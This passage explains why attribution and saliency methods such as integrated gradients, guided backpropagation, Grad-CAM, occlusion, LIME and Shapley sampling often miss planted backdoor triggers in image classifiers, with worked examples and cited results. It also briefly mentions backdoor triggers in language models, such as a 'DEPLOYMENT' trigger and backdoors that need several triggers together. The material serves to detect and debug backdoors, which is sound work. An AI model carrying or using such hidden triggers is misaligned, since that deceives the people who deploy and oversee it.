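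Even a correct map may not alert a user to a bug. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a user who expects to see the animal highlighted may decide that a map highlighting the shortcut is wrong. That conclusion would not be unreasonable, because maps often highlight features that the network ignores.

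## Why do gradient-based maps miss a trigger?

A derivative measures how a tiny change to a pixel would affect the output. Someone looking for a trigger wants to know what would happen without the pixel, which is a much larger change. In a deep network, the two effects can differ so much that the map is dark at the pixels that determine the output. Methods that try to correct for this, such as integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, have other weaknesses.

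Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these failures. A short calculation reproduces each one, but it is much less clear how much each contributed to the poor results on planted triggers.

### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-pixel network as an example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though the pixel has raised the output by 1 compared with x = 0.

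Adding a second feature shows how this can hide a trigger. Let t be the yellow of the square and h the brightness of the hay:

f(t, h) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t) + 0.1h

At t = 2 and h = 1, removing the yellow would lower the output by 1, while removing the hay would lower it by only 0.1. But the derivative is 0 for the yellow and 0.1 for the hay, so the input gradient marks only the hay. Integrated gradients score both correctly. Along the path from a black image to the full photograph, the yellow affects the output only during the first half, so its score is 2 × ½ = 1, while the hay scores 0.1.

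The softmax function causes a different kind of flattening. The derivative of a class's probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), as Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, but at p = 0.999 it is about 0.001. Because the factor is the same for every pixel, it dims the whole map without changing which pixels are brightest, and rescaling the map removes the effect. Softmax saturation therefore can't explain why the map of a single photograph highlights the wrong place. It matters more for methods that add up gradients from several images, such as SmoothGrad, because images on which the network is nearly certain contribute very little to the sum.

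Logits can level off too, and this does affect which pixels a map highlights. When Miglani and colleagues faded in a photograph of a harvester from grey, the "harvester" logit of an Inception-v3 network rose mostly in the first third of the fade and then hardly changed. The input gradient is taken at the full photograph, where the logit is nearly flat.

Integrated gradients include the rise, but they also include everything after it. To see which part dominates, the researchers took 2,500 ImageNet photographs and split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90 per cent of its rise:

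| Network | Position of the split (0 = grey, 1 = photograph) | Size of the flat part's scores relative to the rising part's | Similarity of the full map to the rising part | Similarity of the full map to the flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

(Size is the sum of absolute scores, and similarity is the cosine between two maps.)

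The flat part accounts for only 10 per cent of the change in the logit, yet it contributes most of what a user sees in the map. This is possible because scores of opposite sign cancel in the total. If the flat part gives one pixel +5 and its neighbour −5, the total is unchanged, but both pixels look bright. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the change in the logit. The resulting speckle may have hurt integrated gradients in Casper and colleagues' correlation test.

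Miglani and colleagues propose stopping the integration at the split. This widened the gap between the effects of removing the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring pixels by 11 to 17 per cent, and the maps changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the photograph. The drawbacks are small. The program has to track the output along the path to find the split, and the scores add up to 90 per cent of the change in output instead of all of it. These tests did not involve planted triggers.

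Other researchers have changed the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) picks a path that adapts to the size of the gradients, and *IG2* (2024) changes both the path and the reference input. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that only the straight-line path always gives equal scores to two features with equal values and interchangeable roles, so methods that leave the straight line lose that guarantee.

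Using too few steps can also bring saturation back. Sarpong and Commey list this among the hidden choices that make a map miss important features. Suppose the backdoor is so sensitive that the output rises only between 1 and 4 per cent of the way along the path. With 20 steps, the first gradient is taken at 5 per cent, so all 20 come from the flat part and the trigger scores zero. With 300 steps, about nine come from the rise. A user can catch the error by checking whether the scores add up to the change in output, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

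The trigger tests give little support to the idea that saturation is the main problem. The input gradient does not correct for saturation, yet it did better than integrated gradients in the test by Casper and colleagues. Taking the gradient's absolute value probably helped, though.

### Dependence on the reference input

Integrated gradients scores each pixel by multiplying its accumulated derivative by xᵢ − rᵢ, the difference between the pixel's value in the input and in the reference. If a trigger pixel is black in both, this difference is zero, so the pixel's score is zero however strongly it affects the network's output.

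The credit then goes elsewhere. Take a network that answers "tench" when the first pixel is dark and the second is bright:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)x₂

For the input (0, 1), the output is 1. With a black reference, (0, 0), only the second pixel changes along the path, so the scores are (0, 1). With a white reference, (1, 1), only the first pixel changes, and the scores are (1, 0). Both references give an output of 0, and both sets of scores satisfy completeness. An engineer looking for a black sticker would find it with the white reference, but would see only the surrounding pixels with the black reference.

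*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the effect in an Inception V4 network. With a black reference, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves the black parts of the whale dark. It also gives the hypothetical example of a medical network that takes blood sugar as an input. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be dying, but with zero as the reference, blood sugar would score zero. Black, or zero, can be a meaningful value, even though the reference is supposed to stand for a missing feature, which should score zero.

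The colour that a map misses depends on how the software stores the image. Miglani and colleagues used a reference of all zeros, which was grey after their preprocessing, so a grey trigger pixel would have scored zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions on handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. With zero as the reference, integrated gradients produced different maps for the two networks. The white strokes have the value 0 in the shifted encoding, so they can't get any credit. The difference disappeared when the reference was a black image for both networks.

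*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses several alternatives to a single colour:

| Reference input | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The most distant colour for each pixel | No pixel matches its reference | The reference still contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | Blur resembles missing information | Smooth areas score less than fine detail |
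| Random noise | No colour is always invisible | Some pixels match by chance, so the user has to average over many samples |
| Training photographs, averaged (expected gradients) | The values are realistic | The scores need more samples to settle |

A blurred copy would be a poor choice for finding the yellow square, because the inside of a large plain square stays yellow after blurring and only its border would receive a score.

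Expected gradients did find a planted signal in a simple test. In a version of the MNIST digits, the brightness of the top left corner encoded the label, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these pictures was more than 99 per cent accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients marked the corner. A smoothed edge detector marked the digit instead, producing a map that looks more convincing to a person but is wrong. Integrated gradients with a black reference could never have marked the corner in pictures of a 0, because the corner is the same colour as the reference.

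Averaging over references has not been enough to find harder triggers. GradientSHAP does this, and it did not beat the edge detector in Casper and colleagues' published results. Their patches had random colours and noise, so few trigger pixels would have matched a fixed reference exactly. Blindness to the reference colour is therefore unlikely to explain much of the failure in that test, though it could completely hide a plain black sticker.

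### Edge copying

Guided backpropagation produces crisp pictures of the objects in a photograph, but their crispness comes largely from the photograph itself. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

Suppose, for example, that half of a network's filters multiply a single pixel by +1 and half by −1, and that the weights above the filters are also +1 or −1, equally often. If the pixel is positive, only the +1 filters fire. The ordinary gradient averages the +1 and −1 weights above them, giving about 0. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1s with 0, so the average is +½. If the pixel is negative, only the −1 filters fire and guided backpropagation gives −½, so its map shows the pixel's sign even though the network has learned nothing.

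Nie and colleagues proved a general version for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. With enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about. For 3 × 3 colour filters, about a thousand or fewer are enough. The deconvolutional network method gives noise for this network, but it behaves much like guided backpropagation once the network has a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

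Training makes the map a less complete copy of the image. The lower layers of a trained network respond mainly to edges and certain patterns, so plain areas drop out of the map. To check that the class still made little difference, the researchers computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a trained VGG-16. The two maps differed far less for guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network than for the input gradient. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The input gradient changed a lot, but the maps from the other two methods stayed almost the same. Part of this difference between the methods may come from noise, since two noisy maps differ even if neither contains useful information.

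For the harvester with a yellow square, a map that copies edges would outline both the machine and the square, whether it was explaining the class "tench" or "harvester". Such a map can mark the trigger without depending on the backdoor. This fits two of the results above. Guided backpropagation had the second-highest average overlap on the networks of Lin and colleagues, and it also seemed to mark a hospital tag that the network ignored.

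### Rules that forget the upper layers

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lose information about the class in another way. They pass only positive relevance backwards, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices maps every starting vector to the same direction.

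Suppose every layer has two neurons and passes relevance back with the matrix

[0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7]

A map for "tench" starts at the top layer with relevance (1, 0), and a map for "harvester" starts with (0, 1). Each layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.4. After ten layers, the relevance is (0.50005, 0.49995) for "tench" and (0.49995, 0.50005) for "harvester", so the two maps are nearly identical. Negative entries in a layer's matrix can prevent this. If the matrix had 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, each layer would double the difference.

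Sixt and colleagues found the same behaviour in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs. For the affected methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps for the correct class and a random class was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. The affected methods included guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network, although the matrix proof does not cover these two.

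Only some versions of LRP have this problem. One common rule avoids it because it keeps negative relevance and, in simple ReLU networks, gives the same result as gradient times input. A poor score for "LRP" on planted triggers is therefore evidence of forgetting only if the researchers used one of the affected rules.

One remedy subtracts the map for the other classes from the map for the class in question. This makes the result depend more on the class, but Sixt and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove the underlying convergence. Giving more weight to negative relevance slows the convergence but makes the maps noisier. Of the modified backward passes they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because its rules let positive and negative relevance mix. But DeepLIFT did not beat the edge detector on the triggers of Casper and colleagues, so sensitivity to the class isn't enough, even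 though a method needs it to find a trigger for the right reason.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a more favourable view of these methods. It argues that their maps represent the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel, and notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. A map that shows which parts of the photograph get through the lower layers could well reveal a trigger, but it would not show whether the trigger decided the label.

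### The 2018 randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps merely copy edges from the image. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network with random values in 17 stages, from the top layer down, and compared the map after each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

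The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed it because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a fault in the code had kept these two methods' maps identical when the early layers changed. Their corrected maps still did not respond to changes in the last layers. This failure matters more because those layers determine the label.

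For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. Both methods multiply a gradient by something close to the image, so the map resembles the image even if the gradient is random. In an image of a digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned.

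The 2018 paper also shows that the plain gradient of an untrained network can look like the output of an edge detector. A simple example is a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU, whose output is the sum of all the responses. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to that pixel at the positions where the filter fires. In a uniform area the filter fires everywhere or nowhere, so all pixels get the same value. At an edge it fires at some positions and not others, so the values differ and the edge appears in the map.

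Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomization tests reward noise. SSIM contains the covariance between the two maps, which is zero for unrelated speckle, so a method that produced pure speckle would score almost perfectly on the tests. This favours the input gradient, whose maps are noisy. When the researchers blurred parts of photographs and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect much better than the input gradient or integrated gradients did.

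The same researchers point out that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, changing the upper layers can't make the lake affect the output, so a correct map should stay dark there. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry information past the randomized layers. When the researchers randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values.

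The result also depends on the choice of images. If a photograph has one centred object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of that object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks that ruled this out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one task, each image joined two small photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. In their sample maps, guided backpropagation marked the espresso with the trained network and both photographs with an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this test, but the evidence is a set of examples with no overall score.

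*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that randomizing the weights changes the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, as well as those from DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP. It suggests that random weights may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, part of the change that counts as success is only added noise, as Binder and colleagues would expect.

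These tests are a poor guide to how well a method locates a trigger. Grad-CAM passed them but was consistently bad at outlining small patches, while guided backpropagation failed them but overlapped the trigger reasonably well. The tests are more relevant to noticing that a network has a bug, which requires its map to differ from a sound network's.

### Grad-CAM's coarse grid

Grad-CAM's main problem with triggers is resolution. Sixt and colleagues give the grid at the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-50 as 7 × 7. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell therefore spans 32 pixels. A 20 × 20 square is smaller than one cell, and a larger patch rarely lines up with the grid. If a map marks exactly the cells that a trigger touches, the overlap between the marked area and the trigger is:

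| Trigger | Marked area | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20, inside one cell | 32 × 32 | 0.39 |
| 20 × 20, across the corner of four cells | 64 × 64 | 0.10 |
| 64 × 64, aligned with the grid | 64 × 64 | 1.00 |
| 64 × 64, out of line in both directions | 96 × 96 | 0.44 |

A map with no other fault would still get a low score for most positions, though a person could tell roughly where to look. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph smooths the blocks but adds no detail.

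A cell also responds to much more than its own 32 × 32 pixels. On such a small grid, a few 3 × 3 filters can combine information from most of the photograph. A bright cell shows where the network has recorded a pattern, but the pixels that caused it may be some distance away.

In older networks such as VGG, Grad-CAM can lose a trigger's location when it averages the gradient over the grid. Suppose that a VGG network labels an image "tench" only if yellow appears in the bottom right corner. In the 14 × 14 grid, only the corner cell has a nonzero gradient, say 1. The average over all 196 cells is 1/196, and Grad-CAM applies it to every cell that contains yellow. If the image also shows a yellow harvester, the map marks the harvester as strongly as the trigger. A ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem, because the network averages over the grid before choosing a label, so the gradient is the same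 in every cell.

Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail with one more backward pass, but it also copies edges from the image, and its map stays dark wherever the coarse Grad-CAM map is dark. On planted triggers, it did well in the test by Lin and colleagues and poorly in the one by Casper and colleagues. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer also gives a finer grid, but the patterns in that layer are simpler and less closely tied to a class.

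### A change that predictions do not show

The softmax function compares logits with one another, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The amount can even depend on the photograph. For any function g(x),

exp(fₖ(x) + g(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) + g(x)) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

because the factor exp g(x) cancels. But the gradient of the logit becomes ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ + ∂g/∂xᵢ, and g can be anything. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

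Let t again be the yellow of the square and h the brightness of the hay, both equal to 1. The logits are 3t for "tench" and h for "harvester", so the network gives "tench" a probability of 0.88. Now add 10h to both:

| | Original network | After adding 10h |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "tench" and "harvester" | 3 and 1 | 13 and 11 |
| Probability of "tench" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the "tench" logit for (square, hay) | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
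| Gradient of the difference between the logits | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The two networks agree on every photograph, but one network's logit map highlights the square and the other's highlights the hay.

This proves that logit gradients can mislead, but not that ordinary training makes them do so. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly penalize such a shift. But the gradients of real networks have far more structure than an arbitrary g would give them. The paper leaves the source of this structure unexplained: if the gradients do not depend strongly on how the network separates classes, some other property of the network must produce it.

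This is easy to fix by explaining either the difference between two logits, as in the last row of the table, or the probability, because g cancels in both. To use the difference, the user has to choose a rival class, which is easy for a harvester labelled "tench" but harder when she doesn't know the correct label. Using the probability avoids this choice. In integrated gradients, it can also reduce the noise from the flat part of the path, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. Miglani and colleagues warn that it can instead amplify that noise if the probability levels off at a lower value.

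Measuring how much the shift matters for planted triggers would require computing maps for both the logit and the difference on the same stamped photographs.

### Feature leakage

A gradient can also mark a place where a feature would matter if it were there. Suppose the network adds up the yellow at every position p of the photograph, because the trigger appeared in random places during training:

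f(tench) = 5 Σₚ yellow(p)

The derivative is 5 at every position, whether or not that position contains yellow, so the input gradient is uniformly bright and the square does not stand out. Every value in the map is a correct derivative, since adding yellow anywhere would raise the score.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) calls this effect feature leakage and demonstrates it with the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has two blocks, one containing a digit that predicts the label and the other a pattern unrelated to it. The digit may be at the top or the bottom. The input gradients of an ordinary ResNet18 marked both blocks. In a second version of the dataset, where the digit was always at the top, the gradients no longer marked the uninformative block. In the first version, the network had apparently become sensitive to both positions because the digit could appear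 in either.

Real networks should leak less than the sum above, because a ReLU unit with no yellow in its receptive field usually outputs zero and passes no gradient back. Leakage should also be weaker when the trigger is always in the same corner than when its position varies, so tests that use only corner triggers may overstate how well the input gradient works.

In the simple sum, gradient times input solves the problem because it multiplies the 5 by the yellow actually present and gives zero everywhere else. It takes very little compute, but it depends on a reference value of zero and so has the blindness described above. Casper and colleagues placed their patches at random, which should make leakage worst. The plain input gradient still did better than gradient times input, so leakage can't have been the only obstacle.

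*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* also reports that gradients mark the informative parts of an image much better in networks trained to resist adversarial changes. This training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. It is also of limited use to an engineer checking a finished network, because a retrained copy may respond differently to the trigger.

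## Why do methods that alter the input miss a trigger?

Perturbation methods hide part of a photograph and run the network again. If the hidden part contains the whole trigger, the label "tench" should disappear and the trigger should get a high score. But a method may hide only a piece of the trigger, and the network may not need that piece. The covering itself can also change the output, regardless of what it hides.

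### How each method divides the photograph

Occlusion moves a covering window across the photograph in fixed steps. Where windows overlap, software such as Captum gives each pixel the average score of all the windows that covered it. The window never completely hides a trigger larger than itself, and although it does hide a smaller one, it makes that trigger look bigger than it is. With a 60-pixel window and a 20-pixel trigger, the windows that hide the whole trigger together span up to 2 × 60 − 20 = 100 pixels.

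Feature ablation divides the photograph into non-overlapping groups of pixels, such as the cells of a grid, and hides each group in turn. If the cells are 32 × 32 pixels, a trigger of the same size in the bottom right corner fills exactly one cell. If the trigger is 16 pixels further up and to the left, it covers a quarter of each of four cells, and hiding any one cell leaves three quarters of the trigger visible.

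LIME's superpixels follow colour boundaries. A plain yellow square on brown hay may become one superpixel, while a patterned patch may break into several or merge with the background. Shapley value sampling can use any of these divisions and reveals the pieces in random orders.

Fixed windows and groups are, according to Lin and colleagues, the reason that occlusion and feature ablation overlapped less with randomly placed triggers than with triggers in a corner. Averages over their 36 networks fit this explanation, since two gradient-based methods had no such loss:

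| Method | Overlap, trigger in the corner | Overlap, trigger in random places |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Feature ablation | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Input gradient | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The pattern has exceptions. With a 20 × 20 square on a ResNet-50, occlusion did better when the square appeared in random places (0.68) than when it appeared in the corner (0.50).

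If LIME's superpixels followed the image, its loss needs another explanation. One possibility is that maps that spill past the trigger score higher at the edge of the photograph, because the edge cuts off part of the excess. If a map marks a 40 × 40 trigger plus a margin of 10 pixels, the rectangle around it measures 60 × 60 in the middle of the photograph but only 50 × 50 in the corner. The overlap is 0.44 in the middle and 0.64 in the corner.

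### Redundancy and conjunction

Suppose the network outputs "tench" whenever at least half of the yellow square is visible. The two halves are redundant, so hiding either one alone doesn't change the output. Both halves therefore score zero, and the map is blank.

The opposite case is conjunction, as in the backdoor of Casper and colleagues that turns a wallet with a green star into an "orangutan". Neither the star nor the wallet is enough alone. With an output of 1 for the target class and 0 otherwise, the two cases look like this:

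| | Two halves of a square, either enough | Star and wallet, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only the first visible | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only the second visible | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Scores from hiding one at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

A Shapley value is a weighted average of the effects of leaving a feature out of many different sets, as *Feature Importance* (2023) explains. Shapley values detect each redundant half because some of those sets already lack the other half. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same contrast for language models.

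Redundancy can also be partial. In a forecasting experiment, *TempShap* (2026) used two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one copy at a time credited only about half of the pair's joint value, because the remaining copy made up for most of the loss.

In the star-and-wallet case, the map marks both objects equally, so it does not tell the engineer which of the two is out of place. The Shapley values are also the same in both columns, although the backdoors work in opposite ways. An interaction score distinguishes them:

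I = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

The pairwise score is −1 for the two halves and +1 for the star and wallet. But a photograph divided into 196 pieces has 19,110 pairs, and a pairwise score can still miss a trigger that depends on three or more pieces.

The conjunction of star and wallet obscures the star only if the method treats the wallet as a single piece. Suppose the network can recognise the wallet from either of two pieces. Hiding one piece at a time then gives the star a score of 1 and each wallet piece a score of 0. The Shapley values are ⅔ for the star and ⅙ for each wallet piece. A small window can therefore make the star stand out, because it never hides enough of the wallet to stop the network recognising it.

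### The same trigger in sixteen pieces

The methods differ more when the photograph is divided more finely. On a grid of 16 × 16-pixel cells, a 64 × 64 patch can fill 16 cells. By symmetry, each of these cells gets a Shapley value of 1/16, whether the network needs all 16, any eight or any one of them.

By contrast, if LIME shows each cell with probability ½ and ignores the distance weights, a cell's score is the chance that showing it activates the trigger. For a trigger that needs any eight of its 16 cells, this is the chance that exactly seven of the other 15 are visible, or 6,435/32,768 ≈ 0.20.

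| Cells the network needs | Hiding one at a time | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
| Any 8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Any 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |

Hiding one cell at a time works only for the fragile trigger in the first row, and LIME works only for the moderately redundant one in the second. Shapley values always give the trigger some credit, but they spread it so thinly that the trigger may not stand out from ordinary evidence elsewhere in the photograph.

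Some real triggers seem to be fragile and others redundant. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists tolerance for damaged triggers as one of three signs of a backdoor in a language model. In its example, if the full trigger contains the word "DEPLOYMENT", a fragment that ends after "DEPLO" might also work. The leftover slivers that still fooled an AlexNet in Lin and colleagues' test also suggest that some triggers are redundant.

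By contrast, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports that moving an image trigger by two or three pixels cut its success rate from 100 per cent to below 50. Moving a trigger isn't the same as hiding part of it, but a trigger this sensitive to small shifts is probably less redundant. *Lethe* (2025) describes language-model backdoors designed to work only when several triggers are present together.

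Newer ways to combine contributions do not necessarily help. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even when it adds nothing to the remaining features, and replaces the Shapley average with a rule that targets this redundancy. The rule suits someone who wants a short list of useful inputs, but if a trigger has two interchangeable halves, the map would probably be blank again.

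### The mask is part of the picture

A photograph with a grey or black square in it looks unlike the photographs on which the network trained. For a window that covers the trigger, the occlusion score is the sum of two effects:

f(x) − f(x covered) = [ f(x) − f(x restored) ] + [ f(x restored) − f(x covered) ]

Here "restored" means that the original pixels have replaced the trigger. The first bracket is the effect of the trigger, which the engineer wants to know. The second is the effect of masking the original pixels with a grey square. Some of Lin and colleagues' triggers were greyscale squares, so the mask might resemble the trigger and activate the backdoor.

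Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. With half of each photograph hidden, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Even with only a quarter hidden, the predictions had little to do with the original ones. The network also changed its label quickly when the researchers hid the least important patches first, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause of these changes.

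They then ran LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed only slightly more than random maps. Sampling noise may explain part of this, because LIME had to estimate 196 weights from 1,000 altered copies. Comparing two runs with the same colour would show how much.

In a second test, the researchers blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest and checked how soon the label changed. The ResNet-50's own LIME map did no better than a map for another network or a random ranking. This result also undermines the test, since hiding almost anything changed the label.

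Neither experiment used a backdoor, and a strong trigger may outweigh the effect of the mask. In the test by Ya and colleagues, LIME's output overlapped almost perfectly with the trigger on small photographs, so the problem does not always prevent these methods from finding it.

### What can replace the hidden pixels?

Several remedies make the altered photograph less strange, but each assumes that the user has something, and most have a particular weakness with triggers:

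| Remedy | What the user needs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the hidden area | Only the photograph | Part of the trigger can survive |
| Inpaint it with realistic content | A model that generates similar pictures | It may repaint the trigger |
| Restore the clean pixels | The same photograph without the trigger | Comparing the two photographs already reveals the trigger |
| Drop the hidden patches | A vision transformer and access to its code | It does not work for convolutional networks |
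| Retrain with masked photographs | The weights, training data and computing time | The map explains a different network |
| Correct the outputs | Outputs for many clean and masked photographs | It may treat a real effect as an error |

In experiments by Jain and colleagues, blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it, and they could still roughly recognise the objects in completely blurred photographs. Their blur mixed pixels within a 21 × 21 area, so the middle 44 × 44 pixels of a plain yellow 64 × 64 patch would stay unchanged.

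Inpainting fills the gap with what would normally be there. Sarpong and Commey express the difference between this and a fixed filling as two definitions of the output when only the features in S are visible:

v(S) = f(x_S, r) with a fixed reference r

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] with realistic values

Inpainting the hidden region avoids strange pictures, but the filling depends on what is still visible. If a window covers half of a yellow square that acts as the trigger, the most plausible filling is more yellow, which restores the trigger. Inpainting works better after another method has located the whole trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence called Februus, which uses Grad-CAM to find a suspect region and then inpaints it, so its success depends on the Grad-CAM map covering the trigger. Februus can handle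 triggers that fill up to a quarter of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

Restoring clean pixels removes the second bracket in the formula above, so Lin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues score maps this way. This is a good laboratory test of the methods, but an engineer rarely has a copy of the failing photograph without the trigger.

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and processes them as a set, so a program can leave some out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removed the bias. LIME maps no longer depended on the fill colour, because there was no fill. Removing patches in the order LIME ranked them also changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, which had not been the case for the ResNet-50. Retraining the ResNet-50 with half of its patches blacked out had a similar benefit, but retraining a backdoored network may weaken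 or alter the backdoor that someone is trying to find.

Transformers are not immune if a program blacks out pixels in the usual way. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan turn black, although the tumour is still visible. Their remedy leaves the network alone and corrects its logits z with a linear formula:

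R(z) = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected label for a masked picture matches the network's label for the same picture unmasked. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and works without access to the weights.

With 1,000 classes, however, the formula has 1,001,000 adjustable numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. The training goal is also debatable for finding bugs, because it treats every label change after masking as a mistake, even when the label changed because the mask hid something important. Fitting the correction on photographs without triggers should limit this problem.

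### Why occlusion still came first

The 16-method test suited occlusion. Each trigger was a single compact patch, so a window of similar size could hide nearly all of it at once, which avoids the problem of redundancy. A 64 × 64 window also leaves 92 per cent of the photograph untouched, whereas LIME typically hides about half of the pieces in each copy, so occlusion's altered photographs are probably closer to those the network was trained on. Jain and colleagues found that the bias was smaller with very large patches, which also favours one big window over many scattered holes.

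Two of the four triggers needed a particular object as well as the patch. This may not have hurt occlusion much, because the network can often still recognise a wallet when the occlusion window hides part of it.

The same reasoning explains why Casper and colleagues warn against expecting occlusion to find every bug. An occlusion window spreads the importance of a small feature over a wide area, covers only part of a large feature, and cannot hide several distant features together. If eight dots across the photograph form a trigger and any four are enough to activate it, no ordinary window will change the label. Lin and colleagues had included occlusion in a debugging test in 2020, but Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier test that did, so they could not compare their result.

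### Noise and running time

Hiding smaller pieces of the input gives a finer map but takes more runs of the network. Hiding each pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph separately takes 50,176 runs, while occlusion with a 32-pixel window and a step of 8 pixels takes 25² = 625. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), hiding every pixel separately can take several hours per image, and using blocks of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 pixels reduces the time but makes the map coarser.

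Shapley value sampling also has to average out chance. Take the 16-cell trigger again. In each random order, exactly one of its cells tips the output and gets a credit of 1, while the others get 0. After 25 orders, which take 25 × 196 = 4,900 runs, a cell's average has a standard error of

√( (1/16)(15/16) / 25 ) ≈ 0.05

Each trigger cell's true value is only 0.06, and about one in five will receive no credit. Reducing the error to a tenth of that value takes 1,500 orders, or 294,000 runs. LIME has a different problem with triggers that work only when every piece is present. If such a trigger falls into eight superpixels, only about four in 1,000 randomly masked copies of the image will show it whole.

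In the test by Lin and colleagues, feature ablation was the slowest of the seven methods, taking more than 75 seconds per map on a VGG-16. At that speed, maps for 100 photographs take over two hours, while the gradient-based methods need little more than one backward pass per photograph. Yang and colleagues left perturbation methods out of their benchmark partly because of the computation they require.

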